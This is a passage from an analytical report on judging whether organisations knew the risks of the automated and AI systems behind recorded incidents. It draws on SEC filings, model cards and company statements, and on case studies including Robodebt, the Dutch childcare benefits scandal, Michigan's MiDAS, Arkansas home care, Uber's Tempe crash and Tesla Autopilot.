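The lower limit counts none of the undetermined cases as accepted tradeoffs, and the upper limit counts all of them. Hoffmann's published counts do not record what deployers knew, so a and r are both zero, and the accepted share could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. As a share of her whole sample, the range is 0 to 44.5 per cent. She describes AI failures as "generally unexpected" by the deployer, but this is a general description, not a finding about each of the 89 cases.

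The older CSET codes do not support a narrower range for the accepted share. Counting the 4 deliberate or expected incidents, with or without the 24 unclear ones, would give a range of 4 to 28 per cent. That range is valid only if none of the 72 accidents involved an accepted tradeoff and all 4 deliberate or expected incidents did, and the codes' definitions do not guarantee either condition.

Researchers would have to settle most of the 89 cases from documents to estimate the share of accepted tradeoffs closely. Suppose they settled 20 and found 12 accepted tradeoffs and 8 cases of other kinds. The accepted share of all 89 could still be anywhere from 13 to 91 per cent. Narrowing that range to 20 percentage points would require settling at least 72 cases. A random sample would give a much narrower estimate from the same number of cases, because researchers could generalise from it, but the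 well-documented cases are not a random sample. Most are cases in which an inquiry, a court or a regulator forced an organisation to hand over its papers, and investigators may be more likely to do that when they already suspect that someone knew.

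## What companies said about the risks before and after

News reports seldom reveal what a deployer knew, but many companies describe their risks in their own dated documents. If a company warned about a kind of harm before it occurred, the warning is good evidence that the company knew of the risk. Silence is much weaker evidence that it didn't know, because a company may have no duty, or no wish, to mention a harm it knows about.

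US securities law produces many such documents, because companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in an annual report. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The chief executive and most of the directors sign the report, so its warnings should have reached people with the power to stop a system. A warning in the report counts as grade B evidence because it is the company's own statement.

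### Matching incidents to earlier warnings

*Whose Risks Count?* compared these warnings with incidents, using 9,001 incidents from the three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed AI systems involved in incidents. Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a registered company, and 1,901 of those occurred while an annual report was in force and were followed by another regular filing. A language model assigned each incident, and each filing passage about AI, to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or false information. On samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages, its labels closely matched a human coder's (Cohen's kappa of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement).

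The researchers then asked whether a company involved had named the incident's risk type beforehand, and whether it named the type or reported the incident itself afterwards.

| | Warned before | Did not warn before |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did not disclose afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Companies had therefore given some warning before 852 incidents, or 44.8 per cent.

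Two incidents from November 2024 involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, show how the matching works. In one, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about harmful content from its AI. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet had not disclosed that type of risk and did not add it to its next filing.

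Companies had disclosed the risk type beforehand for 67 per cent of system failures, in which a system made errors, broke down or came under attack. They had done so for only 2 per cent of social harms, meaning damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes or the distribution of power. Differences in candour between companies don't fully explain the gap, since it was still 52 percentage points among the thirteen companies that had incidents of both kinds.

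These figures depend on how closely a warning has to match the harm. The researchers repeated the comparison, first using seven broad risk domains instead of 24 types, and then counting a warning about any AI harm. For a stricter check, they had two language models separately read the passages for 94 of the 845 incidents that companies had disclosed both before and after. Each model classified 89 passages as describing the harm, but one classified only 46 as concerning the same kind of system or use, and the other only 51. Applying those proportions to all 845 incidents gives the estimate in the first row below.

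| What counts as a warning | Warned before | Never disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Same harm, same kind of system or use | about 22–24% | not estimated |
| Same risk type (24 types) | 45% | 50% |
| Same risk domain (7 domains) | 53% | 42% |
| Any AI harm | 71% | 26% |

Matching by the seven broad domains lowers the share of social harms that companies never disclosed from 98 to 58 per cent, mainly because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers counts as a warning about damage to the information ecosystem. A company that anticipated the first may not have thought of the second, so the broad match is too generous a test of awareness.

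### How much a warning proves

The safest estimate comes from the strict match, in which specific warnings preceded roughly 17 to 29 per cent of the 1,901 incidents, allowing for sampling error. The companies involved in those incidents probably knew of the risk, but the incidents make up only about 5 per cent of the original 9,001. Tesla alone wrote 26 of the 46 specific passages. In February 2021 it told investors that it expected its vehicles to be in further accidents causing death or injury, and a Tesla on Autopilot later hit five police officers. Specific warnings from all other companies correspond to only about 9 per cent of the matched incidents.

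A general warning is weaker evidence that a company had considered a particular risk. Before Microsoft's Bing chatbot began inventing things in long conversations, the company had written that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which could describe almost any failure of almost any AI product. The warning shows that someone at Microsoft associated AI with errors, but not that the people launching the chatbot had considered this failure.

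Lawyers also have reason to add such sentences whether or not their company is exposed. *Whose Risks Count?* cites earlier research which found that companies' cybersecurity warnings were associated with later breaches until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to warn regardless of exposure. AI warnings seem to have spread in a similar way. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports and found that the share of companies mentioning AI as a risk rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. They read 50 companies' reports more closely and found a lot of vague, hypothetical and boilerplate wording. In 2024, 26 per cent of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

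The timing also suggests that companies were reacting to AI in general. *Whose Risks Count?* found 972 cases of a company naming a type of risk for the first time. Of these, 94 per cent fell in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and only 6 per cent came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company.

Companies evidently choose which risks to warn about, however, and their own losses seem to guide the choice. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within the same year 1,000 times. Earlier warnings covered 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social harms in the shuffled data, compared with 62 and 1 per cent in the real data. The overall figure stayed at 45 per cent, but it could hardly have changed, because shuffling preserves each company's yearly mix of risk types. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the domain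 of AI safety, failures and limitations, the matching passages named only the company itself as a victim.

Even a specific warning leaves three gaps in the coding of a case:

- It precedes the harm but not necessarily the launch. A system may have run for years before the company wrote anything, so the warning may bear only on later decisions. Some warnings may even have followed the start of the harm, because 865 of the incidents carry the date on which a database recorded them. Among the 1,036 dated by when the harm began, the share with an earlier warning is 42 per cent.
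- It often comes from a company that built the system. When a company had only deployed somebody else's AI, a warning of the same risk type preceded 24 per cent of incidents, compared with 58 per cent when it had only provided the system.
- It rarely includes a probability. Without one, a coder can reject unawareness but cannot tell a misjudged risk from an accepted tradeoff.

### How little silence proves

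In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon had named no AI harm in its February 2018 annual report, and it named none in the February 2019 report, although by then it knew that its machines could injure people.

The same comparison works for the whole sample. Once the press has covered an incident, the company involved almost certainly knows about that kind of harm, so its next filing can be used to measure how often informed companies stay silent. Companies stayed silent after 957 of the 1,901 incidents, or half. Suppose that informed companies were silent equally often before incidents, that unaware companies were always silent, and that a company was equally likely to be aware or unaware. The odds that a silent company was unaware would then be only two to one. For system failures the odds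 would be about three to one, because informed companies were silent only a third of the time. For social harms the odds would stay close to even, because about 98 per cent of informed companies said nothing.

Companies have several lawful reasons for saying nothing. They need to disclose only what matters to investors, and an injury that is serious for a worker may have little effect on the value of a very large company. Amazon had a matching warning in force for 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. According to *Whose Risks Count?*, private investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, but a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can face charges of misleading them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that fear of liability may discourage companies from acknowledging technical limitations.

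A company is most tempted to accept a harm knowingly when its own share of the loss, s in the inequality for going ahead, is small. A small s also makes the harm unimportant to investors, so securities filings are least informative about the cases in which a company might knowingly impose a loss on other people. The filings also leave out companies that were not registered with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

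### Warnings in model documentation

A deployer that uses somebody else's model may learn about its risks from the model card, the developer's description of the model and its limits. *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, by Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, examined 461,181 cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as of July 2024. Only 14 per cent of the cards had a section related to risk. Most of those sections were untouched templates, and 96 per cent were exact duplicates. About 2 per cent of all the cards named an actual risk.

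Rao and colleagues used a language model to sort 37,401 mentions of risk into seven categories, and did the same with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. Four of the categories show how the emphasis differed:

| Category | Share of risks named by developers | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
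| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |

Rao and colleagues call malicious use a blind spot, which goes further than the figures support. The figures measure how often developers wrote about a risk, not how likely they thought it was, and a developer may consider misuse too obvious to mention. Many of the recorded incidents also involve cars, robots and other products very different from the language models that dominate Hugging Face. Still, someone who downloads a model will usually find no useful warning in its documentation, which makes it more plausible that a small organisation relying on that documentation is unaware of the risks.

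### What companies say afterwards

A company's account of an incident could reveal what it had known beforehand, but investors seldom receive one. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) looked for 307 incidents at 21 companies in the securities filings of the following 12 months. The companies specifically identified the incident in 4 cases (1.3 per cent) and reported only a legal consequence in 3 more. In 278 cases they used general language about a similar technology or harm, and 84 of those passages matched both. Chincholikar and Chawla also read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed.

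Most of the exceptions involved money or legal proceedings. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million on its algorithm-driven home-buying business, and General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring of its driverless-car unit, Cruise. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that a missing disclosure does not show a breach of duty. They also did not test whether the general language predated the incident, so those 278 cases are not evidence that companies were aware of the risks earlier.

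Public statements outside the filings are little better. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging responses from developers and deployers in 2023. The editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents. The database defines a response as an official public reply from an organisation allegedly responsible, but Richards and colleagues found that 97 per cent of the tagged reports did not meet this definition, which leaves about 5 of the 163. (They give the count as 5 out of 64 in one place.) The rest recorded reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators, or remarks that journalists and regulators had obtained from the company. In those remarks, companies often shifted the blame. For example, when a program for predicting sepsis performed worse in a hospital than advertised, the developer's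 spokesperson pointed out that customers could adjust it. Even in official replies, companies promised improvement without explaining what they had learned.

However, Xiao, Zou and colleagues found in *What Comes After Harm?* that the responsible party communicated in some way after 51 per cent of 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, which they coded using a language model. They counted any public statement, which probably explains most of the difference from the count by Richards and colleagues. Only 25 per cent of the incidents led to any remedy and 20 per cent to any reform.

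A company's statement after a harm can help establish when it knew about the harm, but seldom shows whether it had been ignorant of the risk or had knowingly accepted it. An apology shows that the company knew by the day it apologised, which helps to code a later decision to continue but not the decision to launch. A claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm is weak evidence, because liability often depends on foreseeability and the company benefits from denying it. An admission that managers had known is more credible because it exposes the company to legal claims, which is also why companies rarely volunteer one. Without an admission, a case usually stays undetermined until a court, a regulator or an inquiry obtains the company's internal papers.

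## Public inquiries into government systems

Government departments keep their planning papers about as private as companies do, but a public inquiry can order officials to hand them over. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which investigated an Australian programme for recovering welfare debts, issued 180 notices to produce documents, received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023) describes the commission's work from the perspective of a barrister who questioned witnesses. Because the government waived legal privilege, he was able to use as his first exhibit confidential advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, confirming that the scheme was unlawful.

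With such papers, an inquiry can compare a warning with the draft that followed it and ask whoever deleted an inconvenient sentence why they did so. A journalist with one leaked memo can show that someone warned of a risk, but usually can't tell whether managers agreed with the warning. Coders classifying a case need to know that to distinguish a misjudged risk from an accepted tradeoff.

Even these powers have limits. Parliamentary privilege barred the Royal Commission from using officials' 2017 statements to the Senate to question their honesty. Memories had also faded, and little record survived of an important meeting between a minister and a department head, apart from an adviser's notes. Compelled testimony can also be unusable in criminal court. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a later investigation of six people from the same affair, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found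 two officials corrupt but did not refer them for prosecution because the admissible evidence was too weak. Criminal courts cannot use the main admissions the officials made to investigators.

Few cases get a public inquiry. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a briefing from Australia's financial regulator, APRA, puts that inquiry's budget at about A$30 million. The inquiry began only after an election had replaced the government that ran the Robodebt scheme. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal had two parliamentary inquiries, after years of pressure from journalists and members of parliament. Michigan and Arkansas had nothing comparable, and most of the evidence there comes from audits, the agencies' own reviews and lawsuits.

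### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services, which ran welfare payments, compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office, and asked each person to explain any gap. If someone did not reply, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the computer spread that figure evenly over the period it covered and billed the person for any benefit they then seemed not to have been entitled to.

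The law, however, based benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. A student might earn A$13,000 in half a year of work, then claim benefits for the other half, when she has no income. Averaging would give her an income of A$500 in all 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and could create a debt she doesn't owe. Incident databases list Robodebt as an AI case, although its central calculation was a division and it did not learn from data.

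According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. Two mothers testified about sons who had taken their own lives while facing such debts.

Officials received warnings from the start, some of them from the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy.

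| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services lawyers doubted that averaging fitted the law, and its policy staff said the debts might be wrong | Human Services kept developing the proposal |
| February 2015 | A briefing told two ministers that the plan needed new legislation | The Cabinet proposal left out averaging and said no legislation was needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports and the main welfare charities' council described false debts | Ministers defended the scheme, and Social Services obtained a new legal advice supporting it |
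| While the scheme ran | Tribunal members set aside debts based only on averaging | Human Services corrected those debts and kept the method |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The government abandoned the method in November |

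Human Services also had its own evidence that wrong debts would be common. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a Human Services analysis in 2014 found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. In pilots the next year, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. If the other 60 per cent all had debts based on averaging, about 57 in every 100 people would get a wrong figure. Some of those errors would have been small or in the person's favour, so 57 per cent is not an estimate of how many people would be seriously harmed.

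The two investigations disagree about what officials believed at launch. The Royal Commission concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet about averaging. It also found that his superior, Malisa Golightly, knew the proposal was misleading. The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed that Withnell had deceived officials at Social Services, but thought he might have come to believe by then that the scheme was lawful. It blamed his branch's "profound ignorance" of social security law, an unrealistic timetable and the pressure Golightly put on her staff.

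Both bodies accepted that the two officials who designed the scheme, Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, sincerely believed it was nothing new. Staff had long used averaging as a last resort when a full investigation left them without better information. Britton and Ryman thought that applying it automatically to people who didn't answer was the same in principle. They overlooked how much investigating first had helped staff catch errors.

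The launch is therefore best coded as misjudged risk (grade A), because officials treated mass averaging as routine although their department's analysis had shown that it nearly always gave a different answer. Anyone who accepts the Royal Commission's harsher view of Golightly could instead call the launch an accepted tradeoff. If only the Cabinet ministers count as decision-makers, it looks more like unawareness, because the proposal they approved did not mention averaging.

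Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, has always said he relied on his department. He told the Royal Commission that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice, and it found this evidence untrue. The National Anti-Corruption Commission did not decide that point, but it accepted that he had seen no relevant inconsistency between the February briefing and the Cabinet proposal. He had 51 proposals for that budget, and department heads had vouched for each. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) wrote that the advice and assurances given to ministers "were wrong". But he had signed the February briefing, which said that legislation was needed. The dispute is over whether he should have noticed when that requirement disappeared from the proposal a few weeks later.

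The decision to continue is easier to code. It is an accepted tradeoff, grade A. By early 2017 the false debts were national news, and the tribunal explained in its decisions why averaging could not prove a debt. Human Services complied in each case but kept averaging everybody else's income. The code is based on that response, because an agency that sincerely thought the tribunal was wrong could have appealed. Officials wanted the savings, although these were already falling short of the forecast.

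On legality, the same officials often seem to have preferred not to know. The Royal Commission found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, told staff to stop responding to a request for legal advice. Her department also hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers and never took delivery of its critical report. Greggery describes a practice of leaving unwelcome legal advice in draft. This conduct would count as deliberate ignorance if the harm were defined as breaking the law, but people suffered because the debts were false, and officials had plenty of evidence of that.

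Several of those involved dispute that they knew. The Goulburn Post quotes the Royal Commission's finding that a later minister, Stuart Robert, cited accuracy statistics that "he knew could not be right". Robert replied that he was the minister who worked to get the legal advice and close the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a Social Services official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, but cleared Campbell and three others of corrupt conduct. The investigators pointed out that serious maladministration is often not corruption, so clearing them does not show that they were unaware of the harm.

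The investigators also quoted the judge who handled the victims' class action in 2021. He thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but saw little proof that they had actually known the system was unlawful. His judgment came two years before the Royal Commission reported, and someone coding the case from it alone would have had a much weaker basis for saying that anyone knew.

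### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority paid parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used an AI model, trained on earlier applications, to select new ones for checking. When officials suspected fraud, they stopped the payments and could demand a whole year's allowance back over a small error. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. The government has since recognised more than 30,000 parents as victims.

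The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. It called this unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021. Neither finding required proof that anyone had foreseen the discrimination, so it remains unclear whether the decision to launch the model came from ignorance or a knowingly accepted tradeoff. A manager might have added nationality without considering its effect, or might have known the effect and thought it worthwhile.

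The evidence is better on how parents were treated once they were under suspicion. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the benefits service, advised its managers in a memo that the service had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the same group that August. The managers did not follow the advice, and Palmen's memo became public only in 2020.

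The parliamentary inquiries described a failure that went well beyond those managers. According to the Dutch cabinet, the first inquiry found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government of the day responded with a "deep feeling of shame". It resigned in January 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and law"), the report of the second inquiry (Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening), concluded that parliament, government and the courts had all been blind. The Dutch broadcaster EO reports that the committee held parliament jointly responsible for the suffering because parliament had passed bad laws. On receiving the report, the speaker of the lower house said that nobody had picked up the warning signals (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

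A finding that everybody was blind is hard to code. Taken literally, it suggests that officials received the warnings and gave them too little weight, which would be misjudged risk. But the officials' main defence was that the law required full repayment, which amounts to admitting that they knew about the harsh results. The highest administrative court did uphold that reading of the law until October 2019.

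This report codes the continuation as an accepted tradeoff, grade B, because of that defence and Palmen's memo. The memo was decisive because in it the service's own expert described the harm to people who could have acted. However, it concerned stopped payments and refused compensation, so it is not evidence that anyone understood what the risk model was doing.

### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced software called MiDAS, which compared workers' claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures disagreed. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when they stopped claiming. Anyone who did not answer within about ten days could be found to have committed fraud, and no person had to review the case. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four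 times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds.

MiDAS followed fixed rules, including one much like Robodebt's. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the software spread a worker's earnings over a whole quarter, so someone who had worked for only part of it seemed to have hidden income in the other weeks.

The agency later reviewed its decisions and found that 85 per cent of the 40,195 fraud findings made entirely by computer, or about 34,000, were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong. The error rate was about half as high when staff were involved, but still far too high for accusations of fraud.

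Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the agency ended fully automatic findings later that year. The public evidence doesn't show whether managers spent the few months in between investigating or hoping to keep the system. The state's Auditor General published critical audits in 2016, which are official evidence about the agency's controls but came too late to warn anyone before the change.

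The court rulings provide little evidence of what officials knew. In *Cahoo*, the officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects public employees from being sued unless they violated a clearly established right. The court refused it because people had a clearly established right to notice and a hearing before the state took their money. At that stage of a lawsuit, judges assume that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so the opinion's description of what officials did is still an allegation. The Michigan Supreme Court decided in 2022 that victims could claim money from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to pay US$20 million. Neither the decision nor the agreement established what officials had known.

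Both decisions are therefore undetermined, and the evidence about knowledge is only grade C. For the decision to launch the software, we don't know whether anyone tested how often it would accuse an innocent person. For the decision to keep using it, we don't know when the managers first learned how often it had done so. The agency had an obvious reason not to investigate thoroughly, since a false finding of fraud brought the state money until somebody overturned it. In the inequality used earlier, the victims' loss was part of the agency's benefit B, as it was in Robodebt.

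### The Arkansas home-care program

Arkansas pays for carers to visit disabled people who would otherwise need a nursing home. Until 2016, nurses used their judgment to decide how many hours each person should get. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced that judgment with a program that sorted people into groups by their answers to a questionnaire and gave everyone in a group the same number of hours. The program used written rules, not machine learning. One woman with cerebral palsy had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32.

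Some people lost hours of care because the software contained mistakes, including in how it handled cerebral palsy. Hoffmann's figure of more than 19 per cent of those enrolled refers to such errors. The care programme served several thousand people, so at least several hundred received the wrong number of hours. Other people lost hours even though the software worked as its designers intended, because their assigned group allowed fewer hours than their nurse had.

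The launch is coded as unawareness, grade B, because officials appear not to have known about the programming mistakes until lawyers made witnesses explain under oath how the program reached its results. The people responsible had to work through the calculations in front of their opponents and were evidently surprised.

Complaints about the cuts began soon after the launch. In 2016 a federal judge criticised the notices the department had sent to people losing hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the program because the department had probably failed to tell the public properly about the new method. A trial judge struck the rule down in May 2018, then blocked the department's attempt to bring the method back through an emergency rule.

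The department argued that nurses had been inconsistent and that a formula treated people with similar needs alike. That is a real benefit, and officials did not necessarily invent it for the court. By 2018, however, they had heard detailed evidence of what the cuts did to people who could not get out of bed or use the toilet alone. The department still tried to restore the method, so the second code is an accepted tradeoff, grade B. Officials may have thought the remaining hours were enough, in which case they misjudged the risk. No court ruled on that question, because the case was about whether the department had followed the procedure for making rules.

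### Four scandals and ordinary deployments

| Case | Launch | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Misjudged risk (A) | Accepted tradeoff (A) |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Undetermined | Accepted tradeoff (B) |
| MiDAS | Undetermined (C) | Undetermined (C) |
| Arkansas home care | Unawareness (B) | Accepted tradeoff (B) |

In Robodebt and Arkansas, officials at first misunderstood what their system would do, and they kept using it after others had corrected them. Under the coding rule, a deployer can almost never be counted as unaware after a credible warning, but it can still stop using the system, or consider the warning honestly and misjudge it. In these two cases, officials defended the method for more than a year after the warnings, and courts did more than managers to end it.

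Major investigations may overrepresent cases in which officials knowingly continued with a harmful system, because denials and cover-ups cause outrage, so they don't show how common such cases are. Suppose 1,000 government systems do harm and officials knowingly continue with 100 of them. If the chance of a major investigation is 4 per cent for those 100 and 0.5 per cent for the rest, investigators would examine about 4 of the knowing cases and 4 or 5 of the others. Officials would have knowingly continued in nearly half of the investigated cases, but in only a tenth of all cases. The real chances are unknown. Routine government audits are a useful check because they often choose their subjects for reasons other than public outrage.

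The four cases are also unusually alike. All concern benefits for people who had little money and little power to object. All the deployers were public bodies, which could continue for years without losing customers. Three of the four systems ran on rules simple enough to check by hand, so their operators had less excuse for ignorance than a hospital or shop that buys a large language model and cannot see how it works. Each scandal also lasted long enough for warnings to accumulate. A small company that switches off a faulty chatbot after a week makes no continuation decision that could be coded, and it is very unlikely that anyone will spend A$30 million investigating what its managers expected.

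## Crash investigations and regulators' findings against companies

Companies seldom face inquiries like royal commissions, but a specialist agency may obtain a company's data and design documents after a machine kills someone on a public road or a shop wrongly accuses its customers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can press carmakers to recall defective vehicles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair treatment of consumers.

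A prosecutor must prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, which often depends on what the defendant knew. The NTSB looks for everything that contributed to an accident, assigns no blame and recommends changes. Federal law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Its investigators therefore have little reason to establish what a manager believed, and they mention it mainly when it explains a missing precaution. However, crash reports may be less tilted towards knowing harm than public inquiries prompted by scandals, because a death can prompt a crash investigation even if nobody suspects a cover-up.

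### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The operator was supposed to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's logs.

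The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, and the software kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. With each change it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict where she was going. It registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking, because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. The car covered about 19 metres during the pause. It did not brake hard afterwards, because Uber allowed hard braking only when it could prevent a collision altogether.

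Uber had also arranged for the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

All this left the operator as the main safeguard. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber then dropped the second person. It told investigators that a new tablet made note-taking simpler and that the change let it run more test cars.

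Uber had identified the danger of hitting a pedestrian, because it trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalkers. It also knew that some operators broke its ban on phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed nine. But supervisors seldom looked at footage from the in-car cameras, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Uber could not document how often they did so, and therefore could not estimate from the 18 cases how common phone use was. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her footage.

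The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Research cited in the report found that people become worse at spotting a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and that long run of uneventful trips might have reassured its managers, but it was also a reason to expect inattentive operators.

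Uber's decision to rely on one operator is coded as misjudged risk, grade A. The decision gave Uber extra test cars, but coding it as an accepted tradeoff would require evidence that managers had estimated the risk about right, and Uber had no dedicated safety manager to make such an estimate. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, so there is no continuation decision to code.

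When Uber resumed testing nine months later, each car had two operators, a camera that alerted supervisors to inattention, and Volvo's automatic braking switched on. Uber had originally said that Volvo's radar and its own might interfere with each other, and it solved this by changing the frequency of its own. The safeguard was therefore feasible, though by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop. Uber said publicly that it valued the thoroughness of the investigation (Fortune, 2019). An Arizona prosecutor had already said that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her conclusion is compatible with the NTSB's, because a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime.

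### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Tesla counts as both developer and deployer here because its software determines where and how customers can use the feature. Drivers are known to stop paying attention or use Autopilot on roads it can't handle.

In 2017, after a fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect an inattentive driver. Tesla did not respond, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla's owner's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, but the software let them switch it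 on elsewhere.

NHTSA later examined 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. It set aside about half, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the closing summary of that investigation, describes a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. It also reports that foreseeable misuse played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard in 59 of 109 frontal collisions, and at least ten seconds in 19.

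The agency also tested rival systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers with a system they could use very freely. This comparison matters for coding because it shows that better safeguards were commercially possible. But "foreseeable" means only that Tesla could have predicted the misuse. Evidence of what Tesla actually knew has to come from the lawsuits.

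In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot near Key Largo, Florida, on a rural two-lane road outside the manual's limits for using the system. He was pressing the accelerator, which held the car at 62 miles per hour, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Over the previous three months, the car had recorded Autopilot locking McGee out for inattention 23 times. He often got round the lockouts by shifting into park and back into drive. Tesla had these records but did not significantly restrict his use, though it is unclear whether any employee had seen them.

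In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $243 million, of which $200 million was punitive damages. The trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the company, lists the case as pending.

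The punitive award is the closest thing to an official finding about Tesla's state of mind. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, the jury needed clear and convincing evidence that Tesla either actually knew its conduct was wrong and would probably cause injury, or showed "conscious disregard or indifference" to people's safety. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had delayed fixing the problem so that its customers' cars could keep collecting data to improve the product. The judge wrote in an order that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted recklessly to develop its product and maximise profit. Like the *Cahoo* opinion in Michigan, her order came before any trial of the facts, so it was not a finding that Tesla had done so.

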